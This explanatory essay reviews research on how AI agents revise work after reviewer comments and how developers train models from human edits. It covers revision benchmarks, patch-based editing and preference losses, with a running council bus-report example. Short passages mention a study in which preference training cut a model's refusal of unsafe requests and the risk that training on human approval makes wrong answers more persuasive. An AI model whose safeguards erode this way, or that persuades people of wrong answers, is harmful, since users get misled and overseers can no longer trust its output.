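*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) describes a more favourable pattern. In 32 of the 60 agent pull requests that the researchers read, reviewers gave concrete feedback and the agent responded with targeted revisions. Projects accepted 30 of the 32. The researchers chose part of the sample deliberately, though, so these numbers don't show how common the pattern is.

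It may be fairly rare for a model to revise its work in response to a comment. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) looked at 364 agent pull requests that projects had accepted. There was a visible exchange of feedback and revision in 28, the reviewer changed the code directly in another 28, and neither happened in 288. People were visibly involved in 29 of Copilot's 49 pull requests but in only one of Codex's 167.

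Many pull requests never receive a comment that an agent could act on. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61.4% of agents' pull requests in popular projects, although some people may have checked the code without leaving a comment. Agents wrote 71.6% of the review comments, and people wrote the rest.

That also limits what we can learn from *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (Haider and Zimmermann, 2026), which sorted about 19,000 comments from the same collection without separating the human ones from the rest. The largest group, 38.5%, concerned features and whether the code worked correctly. Comments on documentation and style were more common in accepted pull requests, while those on testing were more common in rejected ones. Perhaps agents can add a missing explanation more easily than they can fix a failing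 test, but reviewers may also comment on style only when the code already works.

When people step in, agents usually make small changes. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) found a median of two human interventions, though some pull requests had as many as 25 rounds. Copilot did most of its work before the first intervention and much less after it. Small changes are enough when a reviewer asks for a small correction, but not when the reviewer points out that the whole approach is wrong.

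Agents sometimes abandon their work after a person comments on it. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that this happened in 3.8% of the rejected pull requests that had received human feedback, but it also gives a figure of 10%, so the true rate is unclear. Some developers in the Copilot study gave up on commenting and assigned the same task to the agent again, but the agent often repeated its mistakes.

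## Whether the revision leaves the rest intact

A revision can correct the depot figure, as the officer asked, and still make the report worse by dropping a useful paragraph on charging times or removing the link from a sound claim. It can also change too little, for example by correcting the marked figure but leaving the old £1.2 million in the summary.

*EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026), which tests how models revise scientific papers, sorts a document's sentences into three groups for each edit. The bus report would divide as follows.

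| Group | In the bus report | What a good revision does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct target | The marked sentence on the cost of rewiring | Gives the new figure |
| Required update | The same figure in the summary, the total cost, a remark that rewiring is "a minor expense" | Brings each into line with the new figure |
| Protected | The section on the timetable | Leaves it alone |

Any change in the third group is unwanted. It may be harmless rewording, but the officer can't know that without reading the passage again.

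### Research agents that lose earlier content

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, measured unwanted change with a test called Mr Dre. They had five research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations, answer 266 questions and then revise their reports. Experts had listed what a good answer to each question should contain, with an average of 13 to 26 requirements depending on the collection. A language model scored each requirement as absent (0), partly met (0.5) or fully met (1). If requirement i has weight wᵢ and score sᵢ, then

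coverage = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The agents received three kinds of simulated feedback. For content feedback, the researchers randomly picked a requirement that the report didn't fully meet, and a model turned it into a one- or two-sentence request. Format feedback asked for changes such as bullet points or a short summary at the top. The third kind only told the agent to reflect on its report and revise it. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the content and format requests and found all of them natural and 98% concrete enough to act on.

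Two rates describe how well a revision went:

incorporation rate = requested requirements that are now fully met / requested requirements

break rate = requirements with a score above 0 that fell after the revision / requirements with a score above 0 before it

Even a drop from fully to partly met counts as a break. A model judged whether the agent had followed format requests.

| Agent | Incorporation rate, content | Break rate, content | Break rate, format | Break rate, reflection |
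|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 93.6% | 29.7% | 14.8% | 14.9% |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 92.6% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 20.5% |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 93.0% | 38.6% | 23.9% | 8.5% |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.5% | 23.2% | 9.9% |
| DR Tulu | 90.3% | 23.5% | 14.0% | 11.4% |

The agents nearly always made the requested changes, but after content requests they also did worse on an average of 31% of the requirements they had already met. After format requests, which shouldn't affect the content, they did worse on 21%. Averaged over all three kinds of feedback, this share ranged from 16% for DR Tulu to 28% for Perplexity's agent.

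The agents did the least damage when they weren't asked for a specific change. Chen and colleagues suggest that specific requests lead to more aggressive editing. In one case, an agent was asked to vary the sentence lengths in a report about the software company Palantir. The revision had livelier sentences but dropped a whole paragraph on the company's move from secrecy to the stock market.

Citations also got worse. After a content request, the share of cited claims supported by their sources fell by 10 to 17 percentage points for OpenAI's agent, depending on the collection. Perplexity's agent did worst when told to reflect, when 68% of its revised reports had no citations. A model that fixes the bad link in the bus report could also lose several good ones.

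The scoring seems reliable, since two of the researchers checked 30 requirements that the scoring model had marked as broken and agreed with 95.8% of its scores. A bigger limitation is that all five agents date from 2025. After a content request, OpenAI's larger o3 version still weakened 19.1% of the requirements it had met, but it was tested on only ten questions, too few for a firm comparison. Yen and colleagues saw the same kind of damage with newer models.

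### What a 30% break rate means for one report

Suppose the bus report fully meets 12 of 20 equally important requirements, and the officer sends one comment about a thirteenth. If the model carries out comments 93% of the time and has a break rate of 30%, the expected gain is 0.93 requirements. But on average, the revised report will also do worse on 12 × 0.3 = 3.6 of the requirements it already met.

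If "weakened" meant "lost completely", the report would cover 9.33 requirements instead of 12, and its coverage would fall from 60% to 47%. The reports in Mr Dre started at a similar average coverage, 59%, but lost only about 6 points after a content request.

Much of the gap probably comes from partial losses. If each weakened requirement drops from 1 to 0.5, the report loses 1.8 points instead of 3.6 and ends with 11.13, or 56% coverage. A revision may also accidentally improve other requirements that nobody mentioned. Coverage includes those gains, while the break rate counts only losses. Requirements are also weighted, so losing a minor one barely affects coverage.

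The break rate is the more useful number for the officer. An accidental improvement to the history section doesn't make up for a vaguer account of the charging plan, especially if the officer had already checked that account and won't reread it.

### More rounds, and two attempts at a fix

The agents went through three rounds of content feedback on 75 of the questions. Three agents improved gradually, while Perplexity's and Tongyi's made little progress or got worse. By the fourth version, coverage was 9 to 26 points below what an agent would have reached by making every requested change without breaking anything.

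The agents also undid their own corrections. Perplexity's agent satisfied 90% of requests right after receiving them, but its fourth version satisfied only 66% of all the requests made so far, even though the earlier requests were still in the text it was working from. An officer who corrects the depot figure in the first round should check it again after the third.

When a message contained more requests, the agents still carried out nearly all of them, and the break rate fell. This is some evidence for batching comments, as Orca recommends.

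Chen and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the damage. In one, GPT-4.1 turned the feedback into a step-by-step edit plan, with an instruction not to rewrite anything else. In the other, a separate language model with a search tool revised the report instead of the research agent. The table shows the results for content requests, with changes in percentage points from the first draft.

| Measure | Agent | Ordinary revision | Edit plan | Separate reviser |
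|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break rate | OpenAI | 29.6% | 16.1% | 10.7% |
| Break rate | DR Tulu | 25.6% | 14.1% | 9.5% |
| Change in coverage | OpenAI | −3.7 | +2.2 | +5.1 |
| Change in coverage | DR Tulu | +0.6 | +3.4 | +5.8 |
| Change in supported citations | OpenAI | −22.2 | −26.3 | −30.4 |
| Change in supported citations | DR Tulu | −4.1 | +1.3 | −8.4 |

Both methods protected content fairly well, and the reviser cut the break rate by nearly two-thirds even though it was a small open-weight model. But the reviser made the citations worse for both agents, which measuring coverage alone would not have shown. Neither method helped much with format requests, where the break rate stayed between 12% and 17%.

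### Damage over twenty edits

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) studies what happens when people have an LLM edit a document many times without checking it between edits. Its test, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields, from accounting to music notation, and uses real documents of roughly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens.

The difficulty with such a test is knowing what the document should look like after each edit. The researchers avoided it by using edits that another edit can undo:

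1. A model carries out an instruction, such as splitting a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense.
2. In a fresh session, the model receives the result and the opposite instruction, such as merging the files back into one in date order.
3. Software compares what comes back with the original. A perfect model would return the same content.
4. The next pair of edits starts from whatever came back, so any damage carries over.

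Each field has its own comparison program, which counts only changes in meaning. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, while changing it to 800 g lowers the score sharply. The table gives the average score out of 100 for four of the 19 models.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
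| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The first three were leading models at the time, and they lost 25% on average, compared with about 50% across all 19. Python code was the main exception, since 17 of the models returned it almost undamaged. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, scored at least 98 in only 11 of the 52 fields.

About 80% of the damage came from a few rounds in which a document lost at least ten points at once. Half of the runs with Claude Opus 4.6 never had such a round. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the leading ones mostly kept it but introduced errors, which are harder to notice. Longer documents fared worse. GPT-5.4 finished with a score of 91.4 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of 10,000.

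If an officer sends the bus report back twice, the first column of the table is a closer match than the last. Most comments also require smaller changes than these instructions did, and edits that split, merged or reclassified content did more damage than local ones. Of the four comments, the one on the overlong opening is probably the riskiest for the rest of the report, because it means moving the recommendation to the front.

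### Was the test fair?

In a Hacker News discussion of *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, the programmer Simon Willison objected that the models in the main experiment had to write out every changed file in full, which experienced users already know to avoid. Laban and colleagues also gave four models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, and all four did slightly worse with them. But the tools didn't include a command for replacing one passage, so a model had to write its own program to avoid rewriting the whole file. Willison argued that the results reflect the design of this software more than the models. Another commenter pointed out that a person who had to retype a whole document for each edit would make mistakes too.

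The researchers largely accept these limits. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls the benchmark a stress test and says its simple tools don't represent commercial products. It says those products can reduce the damage with checking steps and specialised software, but doesn't report by how much.

The method also doesn't show whether a low score comes from the first edit or its reversal. In about one step in six, the model carried out only part of the instruction. Partial edits are easier to reverse, so the scores may slightly overstate how well the models do.

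The results are also becoming outdated. GPT-5.4 came out 16 months after the version of GPT-4o in the table and scored nearly five times as high, and companies have since released stronger models. The 25% figure is best read as the result of repeated full rewriting by the leading models of early 2026, rather than as an estimate of what one round of comments does to a report today.

### Carrying a change through

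The tests so far mostly measure changes that shouldn't have happened. Kruthof tested whether models make the changes that should follow from an edit. In one of the 122 tasks, the size of a collection of documents changes from 215 to 80. A model has to replace the number wherever it appears and check whether the paper's description of the collection as "neither tiny nor sprawling" still fits.

Models updated almost all the sentences that repeated the number. Five systems updated between 14.8% and 70.5% of the indirect descriptions. A Claude Opus model did best, but its share fell to 55.5% when it wrote a plan first. The papers were synthetic, but a model found descriptions of this kind in 37.2% of 199 real papers on language datasets and benchmarks. In the bus report, the remark that rewiring is "a minor expense" is the sentence most likely to be left unchanged after the correction.

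*What Else Needs Fixing?*, from September 2026, tested the same ability on documents that a user and a model had built together in conversation, such as travel itineraries, invoices and project schedules. Each document was a structured list of about 10, 50 or 100 items. The user then asked for one local change, and the model had to return exactly the right set of edits. Six fairly small models did this in 68.3% to 93.0% of cases. Most failures were missing edits rather than unnecessary ones.

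The models did better when they had the conversation as well as the document. One Qwen model succeeded in 81.7% of cases with the document alone and 90.3% with both. If the officer said earlier in the chat that the training budget is a fixed share of the depot cost, the report might not show that the budget depends on that cost.

Having a model produce four sets of edits and then choose one also raised its success rate, by 3.3 to 12.5 percentage points. Keeping only the edits common to every attempt helps prevent unwanted changes, but it lowered the success rate by 13.2 to 21.3 points because it often discarded necessary edits that only some attempts had included.

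### Asking the model to preserve the text

The cheapest remedy is an instruction. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted small bugs in 400 short Python programs, so they knew the smallest possible repair. They measured

excess change = size of the model's edit − size of the smallest repair

with each size as a share of the program's length. In one case, changing a single line would have fixed the bug, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. Its version passed the same tests.

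Asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible lowered the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the share of successful repairs by 2.3 points. GPT-5.5's excess fell from 0.299 to 0.159 at its high reasoning setting, while Claude Opus 4.7 had little room to improve because its edits were already small. Zhu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a model to make smaller repairs, and its excess was only 0.050 on kinds of bugs it hadn't trained on.

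Prose may be harder to protect this way. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), models that revised abstracts made wider changes than people did, even when the instruction limited them to a word, phrase or sentence. The limit also made the models worse at improving the weakest abstracts. Asking a model to preserve the text discourages the changes that a badly organised report needs.

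### Editing only the marked passage

Software can confine the model's changes to the marked passage by copying everything else from the old version. This preserves the section on the timetable but also leaves the wrong figure in the summary uncorrected. The new passage may also repeat something in the next paragraph or refer to a sentence that is no longer there.

One solution is to unlock the passages that depend on the marked one, but this works only if the software can identify them. In *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026), models updated project files after a source had changed, and some could edit only the items identified by a list of dependencies. In one set of files, the list lacked four dependencies, which left two of the twelve items out of date whatever the model did. One model made only those two errors on its first attempt, and another made two more among the items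 it could edit. In some versions of the test, feedback from a checker could unlock more items for a second attempt. The officer could do the same by starting with the marked passages and unlocking the summary if the totals don't agree.

### Sending patches

With a patch, the model can edit anywhere, but it returns only the changes, and ordinary software applies them. Willison (2026), in *datasette-agent-edit 0.1a0*, describes the tools in Claude's text editor. One shows the file with line numbers, one inserts text after a given line, and one replaces an exact passage with another. The replacement fails if the passage occurs more than once, which can be useful because a failed attempt to replace "£1.2 million" might show that the figure also appears in the summary.

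Text outside the patches can't change, so patching removes the risk that DELEGATE-52 measured for everything the model doesn't deliberately edit. The model may still edit too little. The models in *What Else Needs Fixing?* worked entirely with patches, and missed edits were their main problem. Patches also suit local corrections better than restructuring. Moving the recommendation to the front takes several coordinated replacements, and the result can be disjointed if the model never writes the new opening and the text around it together.

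Willison (2026) relays a developer's theory that recent Anthropic models are more likely to misuse other editing tools because they were trained so much with Anthropic's own. A review product that works with several models may therefore need a different patch format for each.

### Showing differences and rechecking requirements

A view of changes doesn't prevent unwanted edits, but it lets the officer find and reverse them. It works best with patches, which keep the list of changes short. In Zhu and colleagues' study, three experienced developers compared pairs of repairs and nearly always found the one with less unnecessary change easier to review. Software could also separate out changes outside the marked passages, which nobody asked for, and show them to the officer first.

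Reversing an edit can itself make a report less coherent. If the model shortened the history section and moved one of its facts into the new opening, that fact will appear twice once the old section is restored.

Rechecking earlier requirements can catch errors that a view of changes misses, such as a total that still includes the old depot figure. The officer would keep a list of what the report must contain, add each comment once the model has dealt with it, and check the whole list after every revision. This is worth doing because the agents in Mr Dre undid earlier corrections that were still available to them. The checks need to be specific, such as "the total equals the sum of the costs in the table". *DocOps* (2026), a test of agents on complex documents, found that they often reread their work in a general way and missed what the particular task required. Their edits looked plausible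 where they were made but left outdated parts elsewhere or damaged formulas, headings and bookmarks.

A list takes time to write and protects only what somebody thought to put on it. A model that does the checking can also make mistakes. If the model repairs each failed item by adding a sentence, the report may pass every check but become longer and harder to follow, so somebody still has to read the final version from start to finish.

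## Using reviewers' marks and edits to train models

When the officer corrects the depot figure, only that report improves. To improve other people's reports, a developer has to collect many corrections and either train the model on them or add the lessons from them to later prompts.

| Method | What the developer does with the depot correction |
|---|---|
| Imitation | Trains the model to write the corrected sentence |
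| Preference | Trains the model to favour the corrected sentence over the original |
| Passage rewards | Penalises "£1.2 million" and leaves or rewards the text around it |
| Inferred preferences | Works out a rule, such as "take costs from the attachment", and adds it to later prompts |

The developer wants the model to learn to copy costs accurately from attachments, not to memorise £2.1 million, since another town's depot will cost a different amount. A model can learn this only from many similar corrections, and only if the training examples include the attachments.

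### Imitating the corrected text

The simplest method is to fine-tune the model on corrected answers, which makes each word of the correction more likely after the same request. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) showed that people don't have to write the corrections themselves. Annotators described the most important fault in each of 5,000 summaries of Reddit posts written by a version of GPT-3. The same model then wrote five revisions of each summary and picked the one that seemed to follow the comment best. Finally, the researchers trained GPT-3 on the chosen revisions, without the comments.

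Human judges preferred summaries from the model trained on revised summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time. Training on summaries the annotators wrote from scratch gave 28.9%, and training on the unrevised summaries gave 27.3%. These gaps could be due to chance, but it is still surprising that the revisions worked as well as the annotators' own summaries, which were generally better written. Scheurer and colleagues think the revisions were easier for a model to learn. They got their best result, 50.8%, by also using a reward model trained on ordinary comparisons to pick the best of 64 summaries, so comments and comparisons seem to have provided different information.

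In the later HelpSteer3 project, Wang and colleagues found that a model trained to imitate human edits often just copied the original. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) trains only on the words that changed. An editor finds the first place where the model's reasoning breaks an instruction and proposes a replacement, on average less than two tokens long. Training makes the replacement more likely there, while a penalty keeps the rest of the model's writing close to what it was. Copying the original can't reduce this loss, because the unchanged words don't count towards it.

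### Preferring the correction to the original

Imitation makes no use of the faulty original. But an edit also gives the developer a preference pair, with the corrected text as the better version. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, trains on such pairs without the separate reward model that RLHF needs. For each pair, it adjusts the model's weights to reduce this loss:

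L = −ln σ( β ln[π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β ln[π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

- x is the prompt, here the officer's request and the cost estimates.
- y_w is the preferred text and y_l is the rejected one.
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to text y after prompt x, and θ stands for its weights.
- π_ref(y | x) is the same probability in a frozen copy of the model from before training.
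- β is a positive number that sets how closely the model has to stay to the frozen copy.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Suppose the preferred text is "Rewiring the depot costs £2.1 million" and the rejected text has £1.2 million. Before training, the model gives them probabilities of 0.02 and 0.06. The table shows two possible results of training, with β = 0.1.

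| | Corrected sentence | Original sentence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.693 |
| After training, result A | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.626 |
| After training, result B | 0.01 | 0.0075 | 0.626 |

At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.693. In result A, the corrected sentence has become twice as likely and the original half as likely. The expression in brackets is 0.1 × (ln 2 − ln 0.5) ≈ 0.139, so the loss falls to 0.626. In result B, the corrected sentence is half as likely as before and the original one-eighth as likely. The expression is 0.1 × (ln 0.5 − ln 0.125), which is also about 0.139, so the loss is the same. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, training can lower it while making the corrected sentence less likely. The lost probability goes to other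 sentences, perhaps including one that puts the cost at £12 million.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They trained small models to prefer one single-word answer to another, and the preferred word's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every run. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could sharply raise the probability of "Yes". The training update follows the difference between the model's internal representations of the two answers, so what they share largely cancels out, including much of the negative meaning of "No" and "Never". In a more serious case, training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

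Displacement was worst when the model represented the two texts similarly, so small edits are risky. A corrected bus report shares nearly all its words with the faulty original, which makes the original a close variant of the correction. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that training on a preferred answer also raises the probability of its close variants. Displacement is not limited to unusual pairs, however. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average likelihood of preferred answers fell across a whole test set.

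There is also a good argument for small edits, because an answer and its minimal revision differ mainly in what needed fixing, whereas two separately written answers differ in many ways unrelated to why someone preferred one. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues tested this in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), using GPT-4-turbo rather than a person to revise a small Llama model's answers to 32,000 prompts. Training on these pairs worked better than training on pairs in which GPT-4-turbo had written a fresh answer, so the benefit didn't come only from having a stronger writer.

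D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also designed anchored preference optimisation (APO), a set of losses that control whether the probability of each text rises or falls. APO-zero raises the probability of the preferred text and lowers that of the rejected one. APO-down lowers both probabilities, but lowers the rejected text's more, which suits a model that already writes better than the preferred examples.

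### Rewarding and penalising passages

OpenAI's early attempt to train reward models on highlighted passages did not help. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had more success with a separate reward model for each kind of fault. Annotators marked errors in short answers that a small model wrote from source passages. One reward model scored each part of a sentence for relevance, giving +1 if it predicted no error and −1 if it predicted one. A second scored each sentence for factual accuracy in the same way.

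No single passage could be penalised for missing information, so a third reward model scored the whole answer for completeness. To train it, annotators marked the sentences in the source that the answer should have used. This method would work for the missing winter risk only if the source mentioned winter.

In a human evaluation of 200 questions, judges preferred this model in 30.5% of cases and a model trained on ordinary comparisons in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. The reward model trained on ordinary comparisons agreed with people's choices 57.2% of the time, barely better than guessing. The completeness model picked the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time. Wu and colleagues think a specific question is easier to judge consistently than overall quality.

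The rewards also conflicted with each other. When the researchers removed the relevance reward, answers became about three-quarters longer because the model copied large parts of the source. A developer who rewarded only completeness might get more reports with 300-word openings.

More recent systems often use a model to write the feedback. In Text2Grad, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TEXT2GRAD*, describe, training works as follows:

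1. GPT-4o writes a critique of an answer and lists the good and poor passages that the critique mentions.
2. A smaller reward model learns to produce similar critiques and lists.
3. During reinforcement learning, each token in a good passage earns +1, each token in a poor passage earns −1, and the rest earn 0.

On four sets of programming problems, a Llama model trained this way solved 66.1% on average, compared with 62.5% after reinforcement learning with one score per answer. When GPT-4o labelled passages without first reasoning through the answer and writing a critique, the result fell to 59.2%. In a test on summaries, labelling about 70% of the tokens worked much worse than labelling selected passages, because many of the extra labels fell on words that carried little meaning.

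The reward model is unreliable. On general questions, it found only 22% of the tokens that GPT-4o had marked as poor. Text2Grad argues that missed tokens matter less than false marks, since the model being trained learns nothing from a missed token. But on those questions, more than half of the tokens that the reward model penalised had not been marked as poor by GPT-4o.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) also trains on critiques from a judge. The model makes an attempt, receives a critique and revises. The training aims to improve the model's later first attempts, which it makes without a critique. One version teaches the model to criticise and revise its own work when no feedback is available.

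### Learning one person's preferences

An officer who always moves the recommendation to the front may want the model to put it there next time, even if other users don't. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes PRELUDE, a framework that adapts a model's output to each user's preferences without changing the model's weights. After a user edits a draft, GPT-4 writes a short description of the preference that would explain the changes, such as "concise bullet points", and the system stores it. For a new request, the system finds up to five similar past requests, merges their descriptions and adds the result to the prompt.

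This reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. The system had to match preferences to the kind of task. When it used one description for every summary, users had to edit more than if it had learned nothing. For example, the officer may want short openings in council reports but not in speeches.

The user in these experiments was GPT-4 with assigned tastes. In a small check, three people who edited according to the same assigned tastes left 60% of the system's summaries unchanged, compared with 76.7% when the system had the correct preferences. Users can read the stored descriptions and correct a wrong guess, which is a clear advantage over new weights.

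*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) used a similar setup to compare methods that do change the weights. A Llama model wrote summaries and emails, and a larger model played the user. The user fixed everything it disliked in one version and only some of the faults each time in the other. The table shows how much a thorough user still had to edit after training, relative to the length of the draft.

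| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and DPO together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Imitation barely improved summaries when the edits were partial, because the edited text still contained faults. If an officer fixes the depot figure but leaves a clumsy sentence, a model that imitates the result learns the clumsy sentence too. DPO assumes only that the edited text is better than the original. It did better with partial edits, but with thorough edits to summaries it did worse than no training. Models trained with DPO also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers had to trim their output.

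No method was best in all four settings, so Misra and colleagues also tried keeping several trained models and gradually switching to the one whose output the user edited least. This approach was never the best, but the most it fell short of the best method in any setting was less than for any other method.

### One rewrite for each marked passage

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (December 2025), CH-Wang and colleagues had people mark faults and a model rewrite the text. GPT-4.1 wrote demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and AI papers, and Llama 3.1 8B wrote two answers to each. Four annotators highlighted the passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and chose the better answer. One listed reason, "feels generic or incomplete", would let an officer record an omission by marking a nearby sentence.

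The annotators marked 1,303 passages they disliked in 277 answers, but only 145 they liked. The same Llama model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right, and could change the surrounding text if necessary. Each new version of an answer formed a preference pair with the version before it, so an answer with five disliked passages produced five pairs.

The researchers trained the Llama model on different kinds of pairs. Four people made 263 comparisons of the trained models' answers to 40 new prompts. GPT-4 also judged 2,898 comparisons. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, a chess scale on which a model that leads by d points should win 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of its comparisons.

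| Training | Elo, human judges | Elo, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1383 | 1355 |
| Imitating the final versions | 1377 | 1353 |
| Annotators' choices between two answers | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original paired with first rewrite | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original paired with final version | 1612 | 1617 |
| Each version paired with the next, 277 pairs | 1620 | 1602 |
| Each version paired with the next, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 | 1629 |

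The full stepwise method scored 169 points higher than ordinary comparison with human judges, which corresponds to winning about 73% of the time. The 95% confidence interval is 4 to 247 points, or 51% to 81%, so the advantage is probably real but could be tiny. LLM judges sometimes prefer a text with an uncorrected fault, but here GPT-4 ranked the methods in almost the same order as the human judges.

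The intermediate steps added little. The full stepwise method scored only 22 points higher than the method that paired each original with its final version. That corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons, and the difference is not statistically significant. Most of the benefit seems to come from comparing the original with a corrected version. Training only to imitate the corrected version didn't help.

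The choice of loss also mattered. Training with DPO on the stepwise pairs sometimes made the model collapse, which is consistent with Razin and colleagues' results on similar texts. CH-Wang and colleagues tried four losses for each kind of pair and kept the one that did best in a separate test. They kept APO-down for all the rewritten pairs and DPO for the ordinary comparisons, so the results don't isolate the effect of the data from that of the loss.

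### What a pair is worth

Marking took surprisingly little extra time. Annotators spent 455 seconds on two answers when they marked passages as well as choosing between the answers, and 419 seconds when they only chose. The extra 36 seconds is about 9%, probably because reading and comparing two long answers was most of the work. With an average of 4.7 disliked passages per answer, the cost per pair looks like this:

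| Pairs from two answers | Number of pairs | Seconds per pair |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator's choice | 1 | 419 |
| Each original with its final version | 2 | 228 |
| All steps for both answers, plus the choice | 10.4 | 44 |

By this count, stepwise rewriting is more than nine times as fast as ordinary comparison, but CH-Wang and colleagues warn against simply counting pairs. In their results, using all 1,303 stepwise pairs instead of 277 raised the rating by only 14 points. Five pairs from one answer share the same question, annotator and most of their words, so a model learns much less from the fifth pair than it would from a pair from a new answer.

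If the first rewrite corrects the depot figure but leaves a total based on the old one, the new version contradicts itself, and training on the pair of original and rewrite rewards the contradiction. The researchers did not measure whether each step improved the answer.

In Wu and colleagues' earlier study, training on annotators' marks produced a slightly better model than training on ordinary comparisons, although a count of pairs would have favoured comparison. Annotators needed about six minutes either to mark one answer or to compare four, and four answers give six pairs.

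It is also unclear how widely the lessons from the marks apply. On the 100 items that all four annotators reviewed, they agreed moderately on which answer was better (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.47) and negligibly on exact passages and reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues treat the differences as information about the range of human preferences, since annotators didn't have to mark every fault. But each rewrite follows one annotator's marks, and four people are too few to represent the users of a large system. If the same four also judged the trained models, their ratings would partly measure how well the models had learned the annotators' tastes. The method remains untested on models much larger than 8 billion parameters, whose faults may be rarer and harder to spot.

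### Feedback from people or from models

The case for richer human feedback is that people have little time and spend most of it reading. A reader can choose between two reports, mark their faults and explain why those faults matter in only a little more time than it takes to choose. If marking added the same 9% to the time needed, it would add about ten minutes to the 109 minutes that GDPval's experts spent on an average assessment.

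A model can also mark passages, for far less money. Text2Grad puts the cost of GPT-4o's annotations at around a tenth of a cent per sample, while Wu and colleagues paid their annotators $1.65 per example. Text2Grad also reports training the same model on human feedback about the Reddit summaries. The two versions scored almost the same on a measure of overlap with human-written summaries, 0.286 with human feedback and 0.291 with GPT-4o's.

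That tie is weak evidence that human and GPT-4o feedback are interchangeable. Word overlap is a poor measure of whether a summary is correct. The human feedback came from Scheurer and colleagues' project, in which annotators described only the most important fault, while GPT-4o could mark several good and poor passages. GPT-4o was also much stronger than the model being trained, whereas developers of the strongest models have no stronger model to use as a critic.

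A model can also check a summary of a Reddit post against the post, but it may lack the information to judge other work. Yen and colleagues' critics helped with revision mainly when they had the grading criteria, and the same may be true of critics that produce training data. Training on human approval, though, can make wrong answers more persuasive when people miss the errors.

To settle the question, researchers could train copies of one current model on feedback about the same long reports and change only the source of the feedback:

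- People choose between two reports.
- People mark passages and give reasons.
- A model marks passages and gives reasons.
- A model marks passages first, and people correct its marks.
- Nobody gives feedback, and the model revises its reports anyway.

The same model should do all the rewriting, and every group that produces rewrites should use the same loss. The researchers should run the comparison once with equal numbers of reports and once with equal budgets, since model-written feedback could be worse per report but better per pound. The last group is necessary because judges in Scheurer and colleagues' study preferred revised summaries to the originals 59.4% of the time even when the model was given no comment, compared with 63.9% when it was given one.

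The reports should include some faults that a reader can find by checking the attachments, some that require specialist knowledge and some omissions. Specialists who gave none of the feedback would check the trained models' reports on new subjects for the same kinds of faults, without knowing how each model was trained. Asking them only which report they prefer overall would not be enough, because they could prefer a report for its style even if its costs were wrong.

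The test would also have to be large. CH-Wang and colleagues' two best uses of the rewrites differed by 22 points, and researchers would need about 2,000 independent comparisons between those two models alone to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. If model-written marks did as well as human ones on wrong figures but worse on omissions, developers could have the model mark wrong figures and pay people to look for omissions.
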